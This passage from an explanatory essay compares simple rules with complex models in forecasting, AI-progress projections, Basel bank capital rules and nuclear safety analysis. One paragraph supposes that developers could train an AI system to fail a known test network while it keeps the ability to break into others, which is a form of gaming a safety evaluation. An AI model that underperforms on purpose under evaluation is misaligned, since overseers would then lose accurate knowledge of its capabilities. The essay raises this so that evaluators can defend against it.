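*In Defense of Portfolio Optimization* (Allen, Lizieri and Satchell, 2019) goes further, finding that investors with even modest forecasting ability gain substantially from optimisation, after trading costs and on new data. These investors also do better as the number of assets grows, whereas in DeMiguel and colleagues' calculation more assets meant a longer wait before optimisation beat the 1/N rule. However, the result assumes forecasting ability, which the 1/N rule is meant to do without, and investors may not know whether they have it.

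The two sides are closer than their titles suggest. An optimiser who replaces recent returns with a plain assumption, such as equal expected returns for every asset, is also ignoring information. The result combines a simple rule for the returns, which are hard to estimate, with a model for the risks, which are easier. The AI team could similarly combine the measured rate at which the system breaks into test networks with a fixed, openly stated assumption about how many criminals would try it.

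### What counts as simple

The broadest case for simplicity is Green and Armstrong's (2015) review, *Simple versus complex forecasting*, which collected 97 comparisons from 32 papers. In 81 of them (84%), the simple method was more accurate than the complex one or about as accurate. In the 25 papers that gave usable numbers, the complex methods' errors were 27% larger on average. The results were similar for forecasts based on judgement, past trends and causes.

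In one case from the review, a researcher replaced the weights in nine statistical models of US presidential elections with equal weights, and their errors fell by 5%. A model that gave equal weight to all 27 cues from those models had errors 29% smaller than those of the best original model. In another case, a regression with one cue predicted the television audiences of 12 sporting events with 37% less error than regressions with two or three cues.

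The election example shows how unusual Green and Armstrong's definition is. They call a method simple if the people who use its forecasts can understand and explain it, however many variables it has and however much work it takes. A model with 27 equally weighted cues counts as simple, and so does an average of many forecasts, though Brighton and Gigerenzer disagree that averages are simple. The definition even covers predicting the outcome of a conflict by having volunteers play the parties and reporting what they decide.

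Green and Armstrong recommend breaking a problem into parts and estimating each one. By their standard, the AI team's multiplication of attempts, success rates and damage could count as simple, though they warn that multiplying estimates can also multiply their errors. Their 84% figure is evidence against forecasts that users cannot follow, but it does not show that a three-question checklist would beat a transparent calculation.

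Green and Armstrong also made the ratings themselves and describe the estimate as crude. They asked widely for opposing evidence but set aside most of the suggested studies because these equated complexity with the number of variables. Their percentage also compares the average performance of simple and complex methods. If nine complex methods do badly and a tenth does very well, the average can favour the simple methods even though a forecaster who could identify the tenth should use it.

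"Simple versus Complex Forecasting: The Evidence" suggests that complex methods remain in use partly because they impress people. In one experiment it cites, 200 readers with postgraduate degrees rated a research abstract more highly when it included an irrelevant equation. The paper adds that a forecaster can easily adjust a complex method until it supports what the client already plans to do. A company that wants to release a product faces the same temptation to adjust its own risk model.

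### The M competitions

The best record of contests between simple and complex methods comes from the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis. In 1979 he and Michèle Hibon tested 22 methods on 111 series of business and economic data, such as monthly sales. A very simple method that relied mainly on the latest values did best. Some statisticians refused to believe the result, and others questioned the pair's competence. Makridakis responded by inviting experts to submit forecasts in a series of open contests, now called the M competitions.

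Two simple methods did well in the early rounds. One forecasts no change from the latest value, after removing the seasonal pattern and then putting it back. The other, exponential smoothing, keeps a running estimate of the current level and updates it by the formula

new level = *α* × latest value + (1 − *α*) × old level.

With *α* at 0.3, the latest value gets 30% of the weight, the one before it 21%, the one before that about 15%, and so on. In the first competition, published in 1982, these two methods had errors 34% smaller than the average of the more complex ones across 1,001 series. By Green and Armstrong's count, the simple methods' advantage was 27% in the second competition and only about 1% in the third, in 2000. They think contestants had learned from earlier rounds not to enter complex methods that fail badly.

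Neural networks still did poorly. They were 3.4% less accurate than a simple method on the 3,003 series of the third competition. In a later contest where most entrants were neural networks, the typical network was less accurate than a forecast of no change. In March 2018 Makridakis and colleagues compared eight machine-learning methods with eight simpler statistical ones, and The Global Treasurer's *“Simple” forecasting methods are still better* (2018) reported the outcome to finance managers.

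The fourth competition, held the same year, complicated that conclusion. Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos describe it in *The M4 Competition* (2020). Entrants forecast 100,000 series. Slawek Smyl, an engineer at Uber, won with a hybrid method that used exponential smoothing to track the level and seasonal pattern of each series, and a neural network trained on many series at once to extend them. His method's error was nearly 10% below that of the benchmark, a simple average of three kinds of exponential smoothing. None of the six entrants who used machine learning alone beat the benchmark.

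Machine learning won the fifth competition outright in 2020. Entrants forecast 28 days of sales at ten Walmart stores, in 42,840 series ranging from single products to the total for all ten. *M5 accuracy competition* (2022), by the same organisers, reports that the winner's error was 22.4% lower than that of the best standard method, a form of exponential smoothing. The winning entry was an equally weighted average of models, each built from thousands of small decision trees.

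Only 415 of the 5,507 teams, or 7.5%, beat the best standard method, exponential smoothing. A company would very probably have done better with exponential smoothing than with a team picked at random, but it would have done better with machine learning if it could test many entries on held-out sales before choosing one.

The change fits the bias-variance account, in which simple rules do better when data are scarce. In the first competition, forecasters typically fitted each method to one short series at a time. The M4 and M5 winners learned from thousands of related series, which gave them far more data for each parameter they estimated. For example, a shop's sales of one brand of crisps can help predict its sales of another. Forecasters facing a new kind of hazard seldom have thousands of similar series to learn from.

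Pretrained models extend this approach. Developers train one large model on a huge collection of series from many fields, and forecasters then apply it to a new series without fitting anything. Amazon researchers released one, Chronos, in 2024 and its successor, Chronos-2, in 2025. On *fev-bench* (2025), a set of 100 forecasting tasks from seven fields, pretrained models were on average more accurate than exponential smoothing and other standard statistical methods. These scores need more caution than those of the M competitions, because a model's training data may have included some of the test data or closely related series. In M4, the organisers withheld the answers until the end, so competitors could not have seen them.

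A pretrained model with no settings to estimate is about as quick for a forecaster to use as a rule of thumb, even though it may contain hundreds of millions of parameters. Speed is therefore becoming a weaker argument for simple rules in ordinary business forecasting. Their remaining advantage there is that people can see why a rule produces its forecast.

### Forecasts of AI progress

Forecasts of what AI systems will be able to do offer a current comparison of a trend line, a detailed model and expert judgement.

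METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, supplies the best-known trend line. It measures a system's time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the system completes half the time. If the horizon is *h* now and doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months it will be

*h* × 2^(*t*/*d*).

METR estimated in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) that the doubling time was about seven months for 2019 to 2025, and noted signs of a faster pace since 2024. Later estimates by the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic are close to four months. The table starts from the one-hour horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and extends it at both rates.

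| System | Months later | Seven-month doubling | Four-month doubling | Measured horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5.5 | 1.7 hours | 2.6 hours | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 | 2.4 hours | 4.8 hours | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.5 | 3.1 hours | 7.3 hours | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 13 | 3.6 hours | 9.5 hours | at least 16 hours |

The seven-month line was too low every time, by a factor of about two at first and about four later. METR corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered recent values by up to 20%, too little to close the gap. The four-month column looks better partly because people estimated that rate after seeing some of these results, so that column is not a fair test of a forecast.

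Even with this simple rule, the forecast depends heavily on how much of the past is included. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR found a doubling time of 196 days using all systems since 2019, 131 days using those since 2023, and 89 days using those since 2024. Over one year, the first rate multiplies the horizon by 3.6 and the last by 17. Starting later leaves out years when progress was slower and so follows the recent pace, but the estimate is less steady because it rests on few systems.

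METR also warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Too few of them are very long to show how far beyond 16 hours a system can go. The trend line may still be right, but METR cannot check it for the strongest systems with these tasks.

The error has practical consequences. Suppose a company has a system with a one-hour horizon and wants stronger safeguards ready before the horizon reaches 16 hours, which is four doublings away. The company has 28 months if the horizon doubles every seven months, but only 16 if it doubles every four. If it plans for the slower trend and progress follows the faster one, its safeguards will be a year late.

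The best-known detailed model belongs to the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. Its scenario *AI 2027* (April 2025) describes month by month how AI systems could come to automate AI research, with calculations behind the main dates. A physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of those calculations in June 2025. One target was a version of the model in which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes *T* months, then *n* doublings take

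*T* × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)/0.1 months.

However large *n* becomes, the total never exceeds 10*T*. If the first doubling takes four months, the horizon becomes infinite within 40 months.

Titotal objected that this shape had little support in theory or in past data, and that it made the starting point nearly irrelevant. For example, suppose the target is a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. With a constant doubling time of four months, a system that starts at one hour reaches the target in about 30 months, and one that starts at one minute takes about 53. With shrinking doubling times, they take about 22 and 30 months, so a sixtyfold difference in starting horizon changes the date by less than nine months. The forecast therefore depends largely on the assumed shape of the curve.

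In December 2025, the AI Futures Project published a new model that forecast the full automation of coding about three years later than its old model had. The project also graded its scenario's predictions for 2025 and judged that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted. At that rate, a step the scenario placed 12 months ahead would take about 18 months. The forecasters deserve credit for making claims definite enough to grade, but they graded their own predictions, and the grades cover only the first months of a scenario that runs for years.

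Expert forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a US research group, asked specialists and superforecasters (people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests) to predict future AI test results. It later checked four of the questions, which covered standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes a probability of 9.7%, and the specialists 24.6%. The superforecasters had put the chance that an AI system would reach the gold-medal standard at the Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%, and the specialists at 8.6%. In July 2025 two companies announced that their systems had reached that standard.

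The institute has since set up a standing panel of experts. In 2026 the institute said that recent test results suggest the median expert is still substantially underestimating progress. The panel's longer forecasts are harder to judge because they can't be scored soon. In the spring of 2026, its median date for artificial general intelligence was 2050, under a demanding definition and assuming that it arrives this century.

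The detailed model, the trend line and the experts were forecasting different things, so their results do not establish that the first was too fast and the other two too slow. METR's line concerns the length of mostly software tasks, the scenario covers a mixture of test scores and events, and the experts gave probabilities for particular results. No published comparison appears to have scored all three on the same questions, fixed in advance. Until one does, a company has no good reason to rely on any one of them alone, but the record does give it a reason to plan for progress faster than the experts expect.

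### Frequent outcomes and rare disasters

The M5 organisers could compare forecasts with more than a million daily sales figures. Students graduate every year, share prices change every day, and AI developers publish test results every few weeks. A forecaster who keeps making the same mistake in these fields soon gets a bad score.

When disasters are rare, a record without one is weak evidence of a forecaster's accuracy, just as it is weak evidence of a system's safety. Suppose one analyst puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1% a year and another at 0.1%. After 50 years without a catastrophe, the evidence favours the second analyst by a factor of (0.999/0.99)⁵⁰, or about 1.6. The factor would reach 20 only after roughly 330 years without a catastrophe. A single catastrophe in the first year would favour the first analyst by a factor of 10, but too late for the forecast to serve its purpose.

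Success in the contests doesn't carry over to disasters, either. Exponential smoothing and the no-change forecast work well because next month usually resembles this month, but that assumption fails in a disaster. In the AI forecasts, a time horizon indicates when a system might be able to do something dangerous, but not how many people would try to misuse it or whether the safeguards would hold. Even correct forecasts of every future horizon would therefore not provide an estimate of the harm.

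Researchers can learn more from serious failures when there are enough of them to count. Bank failures are one example, because a single financial crisis can cause hundreds of them.

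## Simple ratios and risk-weighted models in bank regulation

A bank funds its loans mostly with borrowed money, such as customers' deposits, and partly with capital, the money that belongs to its shareholders. Losses reduce the capital first. If losses use up all the capital, the bank can't repay its lenders in full, and it fails unless somebody rescues it. Regulators therefore require a minimum amount of capital, which they have set using both simple ratios and risk models.

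### From one ratio to internal models

The simplest requirement is a minimum leverage ratio:

leverage ratio = capital / total assets.

A government bond and a loan to a struggling restaurant count equally, so the ratio is a form of equal weighting. Risk-weighted requirements count safer assets for less. Basel I, an international agreement of 1988, put every asset into one of four categories with a fixed weight between 0% and 100%. A loan to a company counted in full and a mortgage counted for half. The requirement was

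minimum capital = 8% × (sum of each asset × its risk weight).

A bank with $4.8 billion of capital could therefore hold $60 billion of company loans or $120 billion of mortgages.

Every company loan had the same weight, however likely the company was to default. Critics argued that this encouraged banks to keep their riskiest loans, which required no more capital than safe ones and were likely to earn more. The revised agreement of 2004, Basel II, tied capital more closely to risk. Under its standardised approach, the weight of a company loan ranged from 20% to 150%, depending on the company's rating from an outside agency. With their supervisors' approval, banks could instead use an internal ratings-based approach, which relied on their own models.

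Under the internal approach, the bank sorts its borrowers into grades, estimates the share of each grade that will default within a year, and enters that estimate into a formula supplied by the regulators. The formula estimates how many borrowers would default in a very bad year and sets capital so that losses should exceed it only once in 1,000 years.

If a bank expects 1% of the borrowers in a grade to default, the formula puts defaults in the very bad year at 14%. If the bank loses 45% of each defaulted loan, it loses 6.3% of what it lent to the grade in that year. The formula subtracts the 0.45% that the bank expects to lose in an average year and must cover separately, then adds about a quarter for loans that last two and a half years. The bank therefore needs $7.39 of capital for every $100 it has lent, compared with $8 under Basel I. It would need $2.37 if it expected 0.1% of borrowers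 to default, and $11.99 if it expected 5%.

Aikman, Galesic and colleagues (2014) estimate in *Taking uncertainty seriously* that the number of calculations used to determine a large bank's capital requirement has grown within a generation from fewer than ten to hundreds of thousands, perhaps millions.

### The case for simpler rules

In August 2012 Andrew Haldane, then the Bank of England's executive director for financial stability, criticised this trend at an annual conference of central bankers in Jackson Hole, Wyoming. *The Dog and the Frisbee* (Haldane and Madouros, 2012) opens with the example of a border collie catching a frisbee. A physicist calculating how to catch one would need to allow for wind speed, rotation and gravity, but an average dog can do it. Kwak (2012) explains that the dog follows a single visual rule of thumb and ignores the other factors.

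The Bank of England's summary of *The dog and the frisbee* (2012) lists three objections to complex rules: they need information that is expensive to collect and process, they rely on over-fitted models that predict badly, and they lead people to focus on satisfying the rules. Haldane and Madouros found in their tests that the leverage ratio and measures based on share prices predicted the financial crisis better than risk-weighted measures did. They wanted regulators to trust internal models less, give the leverage ratio the same standing as risk-weighted ratios, and replace much of the rulebook with the judgement of experienced supervisors. They also suggested charging banks for their complexity.

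José De Gregorio, a former governor of Chile's central bank, discussed the paper at the conference, where he supported its spirit but doubted the analogy. De Gregorio (2012), *Comments on The Dog and the Frisbee*, points out that simple strategies succeed at frisbee or billiards because players practise and drop the ones that fail. Large financial crises happen once or twice a century, so regulators get little practice and can't easily find out which simple rule works. This objection is serious because it applies to every rare catastrophe.

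De Gregorio also disagreed with Haldane and Madouros that complex rules cause defensive behaviour. He thought that fear of blame produces the complex rules. Legislatures write long laws because they will be criticised if a crisis starts in an area that a short law left out. Regulators then write detailed manuals to avoid accusations of negligence, and banks lobby for exemptions that make the rules longer still. If he is right, regulators who adopt a simple rule will face steady pressure to add to it.

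### Capital rules on simulated loans

Aikman and colleagues, including Gigerenzer and several Bank of England economists, tested the three Basel approaches on an imaginary bank. Their 2021 journal version of *Taking uncertainty seriously* reports the same results. They took yearly default rates on company bonds from 1920 to 2011, cut them into overlapping ten-year blocks, and joined blocks at random to make 100 artificial histories of 100,000 years each. The bank's mix of company loans resembled that of four large British banks. Under the internal approach, it estimated default rates from the previous five years of data, the shortest period the Basel rules allowed.

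A breach is a year in which losses exceed the required capital. The internal approach led to about one breach in 100 years, ten times as many as its designers intended, while the simpler approaches led to none. But the bank held only about two-thirds as much capital under the internal approach, which explains part of the difference. The table gives results by credit rating, from very safe loans (AA) to very risky ones (CCC to C). Spare capital is the average amount left after losses, as a percentage of the loans.

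| Loans | Breaches per 100 years: internal | Basel I | Standardised | Spare capital: internal | Basel I | Standardised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 2.4 | 0 | 0 | 1.2% | 8.0% | 1.6% |
| BB | 3.1 | 0 | 0 | 6.6% | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| B | 1.9 | 1.2 | 0 | 10.1% | 6.0% | 10.4% |
| CCC to C | 6.4 | 30 | 18.7 | 16.6% | 6.0% | 8.8% |
| Whole portfolio | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4% | 8% | 6% |

For AA loans, the bank had no breaches under Basel I, which is unsurprising because Basel I left it with nearly seven times as much spare capital as the internal approach. But the bank also had no breaches under the standardised approach, with only slightly more capital than under the internal approach. For B-rated loans, Basel I led to fewer breaches than the internal approach with about 40% less spare capital, so extra capital cannot explain its advantage there.

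Aikman and colleagues also rescaled the standardised weights so that each grade required the same average capital as under the internal approach. The standardised approach still did better, so extra capital does not explain all of its advantage. They give no figures for this comparison, so it does not show how much of the advantage extra capital does explain.

The rest of the advantage comes from timing. Suppose 1% of a grade's borrowers default each year for five years. The formula requires capital of 7.8% of the loans, including the allowance for expected losses. If 20% of the borrowers default in the sixth year and the bank loses 45% of each of their loans, it loses 9% of the total, which is more than its capital. The five-year average default rate jumps to 4.8%, and the requirement rises to about 14%, just after the bank has lost its capital. After five more years at 1%, the bad year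 drops out of the average and the requirement falls back to 7.8%. Fixed weights require the same capital throughout. The internal approach has too much variance because it relies on too few years.

The ranking reverses for the riskiest loans, those rated CCC to C. For these loans, the standardised approach led to about three times as many breaches as the internal approach, and Basel I to nearly five times as many. Fixed weights were far too low for borrowers who default this often, while five years of data contain enough defaults to be informative. The internal approach also required two to three times as much capital for these loans, so its lower number of breaches again partly reflects the extra capital. Loans with these ratings made up only about 2% of the large British banks' company lending.

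Aikman and colleagues created artificial default rates with heavier tails by keeping the average and variance fixed while making long calm periods and sudden bursts of defaults more common. The internal approach tended to perform worse as the bursts became more extreme. It performed better with more data. With about 20 years of data instead of five, the bank had the intended one breach in 1,000 years. However, estimates based on a longer window adapt slowly if the economy changes permanently.

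The artificial histories rearrange real years, so no grade has a worse year than its worst between 1920 and 2011. The absence of breaches under the simple approaches is therefore weak evidence of how they would perform in an unprecedented disaster, however many thousands of years the simulation covers. Aikman and colleagues also stress that real banks had dangerously little capital under Basel I before the crisis. The simulation compares ways of distributing capital among company loans, and cannot show that Basel I required enough capital.

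### Which ratios warned of failure

Aikman and colleagues collected the accounts of 116 banks in 25 countries, nearly all of the world's banks with more than $100 billion in assets at the end of 2006. By the end of 2009, 42 of them had failed. Few large banks went bankrupt outright, so the failures include banks that governments nationalised or supported heavily.

For each of 11 indicators, the researchers looked for the cut-off that best separated the two groups. They scored each cut-off by the formula

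½ × (false-alarm rate − hit rate),

where the hit rate is the share of failed banks that the indicator flagged and the false-alarm rate is the share of survivors it flagged. A useless indicator scores 0 and a perfect one scores −0.5.

The best cut-off for the leverage ratio was 4.15%. It flagged 74% of the banks that failed and 35% of those that survived, for a score of −0.20. The risk-weighted ratio did worse, at −0.11, although it used the same measure of capital. The unweighted ratio also did better when capital was measured by the bank's stock market value, scoring −0.20 against −0.15 for the weighted ratio. Wholesale funding, which banks borrow from other financial institutions and markets, can disappear quickly in a crisis. Its total also scored −0.20.

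Not all simple measures scored well. The share of a bank's assets held in cash and government bonds is easy to calculate, but it scored only −0.07, the same as a complicated measure that weights each source of funding by its stability.

### Two banks in a decision tree

A bank with plenty of capital can still fail if its lenders all want their money back at once. Aikman and colleagues therefore combined four indicators in a fast-and-frugal tree, taking the cut-offs from the data and the order of the questions from economic reasoning:

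1. Is the leverage ratio below 4.1%? If yes, the bank gets a red flag.
2. If no, is its stock-market value below 16.8% of its risk-weighted assets? If yes, it gets a red flag.
3. If no, is its wholesale funding below $177 billion? If yes, it gets a green flag.
4. If no, are its loans to ordinary customers more than 1.4 times their deposits? If yes, it gets a red flag; if no, a green flag.

The Swiss bank UBS, which later needed government support, had a leverage ratio of 1.7% at the end of 2006, so the tree gives it a red flag at the first question. Its stock-market value was comfortably above the second cut-off and its loans were well below 1.4 times its deposits, but the tree ignores these good signs. A regression would have weighed them against the low leverage ratio and might have given a weaker warning.

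The tree misses Wachovia, a large US bank that also got into trouble in the crisis. Its leverage ratio was 5.6% and its stock-market value was 20.4% of its risk-weighted assets, so it passes the first two questions. It doesn't get a green flag at the third because it had too much wholesale funding, but it gets one at the fourth because its loans were only 1.21 times its deposits. Much of its trouble came from subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with poor credit). The tree has no question about these, and a regression on the same four indicators would not have measured them either.

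Over all the banks, the tree flagged 82% of those that failed and 50% of those that survived. It did slightly worse than the leverage ratio alone on the equally weighted score. If every bank had complete data, these rates would mean that the tree caught three or four more failures than the leverage ratio and raised 11 more false alarms. The tree is therefore better only if missing a failing bank is more than about three times as bad as wrongly flagging a sound one. If a supervisor responds to a flag by examining the bank more closely, a miss is surely much more than three times as bad as a false alarm. But closing every flagged bank would be ruinous, because the tree flagged half of the banks that survived.

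More than a third of the banks in this sample failed, which also makes the tree's flags look more informative than they would be in an ordinary year. If one bank in 100 were about to fail and the tree's hit and false-alarm rates stayed the same, it would raise about 60 false alarms for every failure it caught. That many false alarms might be acceptable in a first screening, but not in a final judgement.

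Aikman and colleagues compared trees with logistic regression, a standard formula for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. They fitted both on 70% of the banks and tested them on the rest, repeating this 1,000 times. The regression did better than a tree built by an algorithm when both used all four indicators, but worse when both left out total wholesale funding. The tree based on economic reasoning did slightly better than the algorithm's tree in both cases. Trees and regression performed roughly equally well overall, so a tree is preferable where people need to explain or check the result quickly.

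### What the failure study can establish

The 82% and 50% figures are in-sample results, because the researchers set the cut-offs using the same banks. The repeated splits are a better test but not a fully independent one, because the researchers had already picked the four indicators after seeing how well they separated all the banks, and they chose the order of the questions knowing how the crisis had unfolded. The choice of indicators also helped the regression, so it does not explain the near tie, but both methods might do worse in another crisis.

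All 42 failures also occurred in the same crisis. Many of the banks had similar investments and relied on the same markets for funding, so their failures provide less information than 42 independent ones would. Because wholesale funding dried up in that crisis, an indicator of dependence on it was bound to look like a good predictor of failure.

The study doesn't test internal models, either. Banks reported their 2006 capital ratios under Basel I, which used a few fixed risk categories, so the leverage ratio outperformed a crude set of weights rather than the elaborate calculations that Haldane and Madouros criticised. The simulation included internal models, but its simulated bank never changed its behaviour in response to the rules. Neither study measures how banks with internal models behave in a real crisis.

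### How a rule loses force

The leverage ratio was a weaker predictor among the US banks in the sample, which, unlike most of the others, already had to meet a minimum leverage ratio before the crisis. De Gregorio thinks the ratio predicted failure so well mainly because most banks elsewhere faced no such limit. Once regulators set a limit, every bank has to meet it, so the regulated measure no longer separates weak banks from strong ones. He expected that if regulators had limited leverage instead, the risk-weighted ratio would have been the better predictor.

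Suppose a regulator acts on the study and requires a leverage ratio of at least 4.15%. A bank with $100 billion of assets and $3 billion of capital has a ratio of 3%. It could meet the requirement by raising more capital, which would make it safer, or by selling $28 billion of government bonds and using the money to repay debt. The sale would raise its ratio to 3/72, or 4.17%. A supervisor who relied on the ratio would then consider the bank sound, although it would have no more capital, the same risky loans, and fewer assets to sell quickly if its remaining lenders wanted their money back.

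This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which holds that a statistical relationship tends to break down when people use it for control. A forecaster can keep using the leverage ratio as long as banks have no reason to change it, but regulating banks by that ratio gives them a reason.

Results from a larger sample in Haldane and Madouros's paper fit this explanation. De Gregorio notes that among 8,500 insured US banks, most far smaller than those in the international study, risk-weighted ratios predicted failure better than leverage ratios. The evidence is ambiguous, because US banks had to meet risk-weighted requirements too, and the weights may have suited ordinary small banks better. Simple rules again performed better when the analysis included a wider set of indicators that supervisors use.

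Banks can also exploit risk weights. De Gregorio argues that they moved into assets whose weights were too low, above all mortgages, and so borrowed more without lowering their risk-weighted ratio. In the Basel I example, a bank that replaces $60 billion of company loans with $120 billion of mortgages needs no extra capital, but its leverage ratio falls from 8% to 4%.

Internal models add a further loophole because the bank estimates the risk itself. Under the Basel II formula, a bank that lowers its estimate of a grade's default rate from 1% to 0.5% cuts the capital it needs by about a quarter, from $7.39 to $5.57 per $100, without changing any loans. The supervisor would struggle to prove the estimate wrong. In a grade with 200 borrowers, a 0.5% rate implies one default a year, but even if the true rate is 1%, there is a 40% chance of one default or none. Real defaults come in clusters,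 so the supervisor may need many years of data to tell the two rates apart.

Aikman and colleagues argue that banks will try to game any rule, and that supervisors can spot gaming more easily when the rule is simple. This seems right for the internal models, where an optimistic estimate may not show up in the accounts as a bond sale would. But they did not measure how often banks gamed either kind of rule. A simple rule can also be easier to game, because everyone knows exactly which number to change.

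Supervisors could keep some of their criteria private, which may make them harder for banks to game but also makes them harder for the public to check. In the Kansas City Fed's *General Discussion*, a transcript of the debate at Jackson Hole, Patrick Honohan, then governor of Ireland's central bank, said that a supervisor's judgement amounts to a very complex set of unwritten rules, which banks cannot game. The economist Adam Posen replied that simple rules exist to constrain supervisors, and he considered the added discretion the weakest part of the proposal. He blamed the lax regulation before the crisis on senior officials who had chosen to allow it.

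The same problem affects the AI team's checklist, which starts with the test network. If the company's developers know which network the team uses, they can train the system to fail there but still be able to break into others. The team would need to change the network regularly or keep its details from the developers.

### Models with floors

Erkki Liikanen, then governor of Finland's central bank, asked Haldane whether simple limits should replace risk weights or be added to them. He said that adding them would not be simple but could make sense. Haldane and Madouros's own proposal would add them, putting the two ratios on an equal footing.

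The two ratios work well together because the leverage ratio limits holdings of assets with low risk weights, while the risk-weighted ratio sets a tighter limit on riskier assets. The table shows how much of a single kind of asset a bank with $4.8 billion of capital could hold under the Basel I weights, a 4% leverage ratio, or both. Government bonds have a weight of zero in this example.

| Asset | Risk weights only | Leverage ratio only | Both |
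|---|---|---|---|
| Company loans | $60 billion | $120 billion | $60 billion |
| Mortgages | $120 billion | $120 billion | $120 billion |
| Government bonds | No limit | $120 billion | $120 billion |

The leverage ratio limits how much a bank can borrow to buy assets that the risk weights treat as safe, and the risk weights prevent the bank from filling its balance sheet with risky loans.

Another combination uses a model but sets a floor under its estimates. Basel II already had a floor of 0.03% a year on estimated default rates. Aikman and colleagues had lowered it almost to zero in the results above to see how the model performed by itself. Restoring it substantially improved the internal approach for loans rated BB or better. They then set a floor for each grade at half its historical default rate. This removed every breach for loans rated from AA to B, generally with less capital than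 the standardised approach required. For the riskiest loans, it reduced the number and size of breaches by about a third.

This is the most useful result in the simulation. The model can still raise the requirement for risky borrowers, and the floor stops the requirement from falling too low when the model's data come from a calm period and leave out past crises. However, the floor was certain to be about right because Aikman and colleagues based it on the same historical default rates they had used to build the simulated future. A real floor would lack this advantage, and nobody knows the historical rate for a new kind of loan or a new technology.

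Some national regulators have added their own floors. Internal models had reduced the risk weights on some European banks' mortgages to 5%, which under Basel's 8% capital requirement means $0.40 of capital for every $100 lent. Sweden's regulator set a minimum weight of 25%, which raises the required capital to $2.

In December 2017 the Basel Committee, which writes the international rules, agreed on a broader limit called the output floor. A bank's total risk-weighted assets must be at least 72.5% of what they would be under the standardised approach. If a bank's internal models give $60 billion and the standardised approach gives $100 billion, the bank must use $72.5 billion. With a capital requirement of 8%, it then needs $5.8 billion of capital instead of $4.8 billion. In Aikman and colleagues' simulation, the internal approach required about two-thirds as much capital as the simpler ones,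 so a floor at this level would have raised the internal approach's requirement somewhat in an average year, and by more after a long calm period.

In *Regulatory complexity, uncertainty and systemic risk*, Maurizio Trapanese of the Bank of Italy describes the final Basel III agreement, which includes the output floor, as a step back towards simplicity. The floor itself is simple, but a bank that uses internal models must now also calculate its requirement under the standardised approach, which adds work.

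Governments have adopted the floor at different speeds. The European Union introduced it at 50% in January 2025, with increases scheduled to 55% in 2026 and 72.5% in 2030. That same month, the Bank of England postponed the British version to January 2027. US regulators proposed an output floor in July 2023, but banks objected strongly to the wider package of rules, and the regulators had not adopted the floor by the end of 2025. A 2010 US law already prevented large banks from using internal models to go below the general minimum for other banks, which is stricter in principle than a 72.5% floor.

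Unlike the floors in the simulation, the output floor applies to a bank's total, so an implausibly low estimate for mortgages can go uncorrected if the estimates for other loans are high enough. It also depends on the standardised weights being roughly right. De Gregorio warned in 2012 that the zero weight on government debt could cause the same trouble as the low weight on mortgages had. The output floor does not help with that, because 72.5% of zero is zero. Only the leverage ratio limits how much of this debt a bank can hold.

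## Fixed safety rules and calculated risk in nuclear power and spaceflight

Large reactor accidents and spacecraft losses are much rarer than bank failures, so engineers have few cases for judging which safeguards work. Nuclear regulators began with fixed rules that needed no probabilities. From the 1970s they added detailed calculations of how likely accidents were.

### Rules that need no probabilities

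In the late 1940s, a committee advising the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then ran and regulated American reactors, proposed a one-line rule for protecting the public. Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400*, gives its formula for the size of the empty zone around a reactor:

distance in miles = 0.01 × √(power in kilowatts).

A 250-megawatt reactor at Hanford, the weapons site in Washington state, needed a five-mile safety zone. A modern reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat would need about 17 miles. The committee argued that it knew too little to recommend anything less. But the zones extended beyond even Hanford's huge site, and the government wanted the plutonium, so the committee had to look for other safeguards.

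Regulators came to rely on design-basis accidents, the accidents that a plant's designers must show it can withstand. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) chose events it considered credible, such as a major pipe break or a loss of outside electricity. Designers could ignore a meteor strike, which was possible but not considered credible. A plant that can withstand every accident on the list may still be vulnerable to an unlisted one, or to two minor faults at once.

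The single-failure criterion requires a safety system to keep working if any one of its components fails. Designers usually meet it by adding a second pump or valve. The criterion does not depend on how often components fail, so two unreliable pumps satisfy it and one very reliable pump does not. It also does not cover separate failures that happen together, which are more likely when the same mechanic has serviced both pumps.

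Defence in depth places several barriers between the danger and the public. To escape from a typical reactor, radioactive material must get through the metal tubes that hold the fuel, then the sealed cooling system, then the containment building. The principle doesn't specify how many barriers are enough, and one event can weaken several safeguards. In March 1975, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama burned for seven hours and damaged more than 1,600 electrical cables, 628 of them important to safety. The operators could not monitor the plant normally and had to make emergency repairs to shut it down safely.

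### Two pumps in a fault tree

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) splits an accident into events, assigns each a probability and combines the probabilities. An event tree works forward from an initial fault, such as a burst pipe, through the safety systems that might work or fail. A fault tree works backward from the failure of one system to the broken parts and human mistakes that could cause it. The branches of a fault tree meet at AND gates, where every event must happen, and OR gates, where any one is enough.

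Suppose a reactor has two emergency pumps, either of which can supply enough water, and each fails once in 100 demands. The water stops only if both fail, which calls for an AND gate. If the failures are independent, the probability is

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or one in 10,000.

Now suppose that a tenth of each pump's failures have a cause that disables both, such as a mechanic who makes the same mistake twice. The tree then needs an OR gate, because the water stops if the shared cause occurs or if both pumps fail separately. The shared cause has a probability of 0.001, and each pump fails by itself with a probability of 0.009, so the total is approximately

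0.001 + 0.009² = 0.00108, or about one in 1,000.

| Identical pumps | All failures independent | A tenth of failures shared |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Two | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 925 |
| Three | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 999 |

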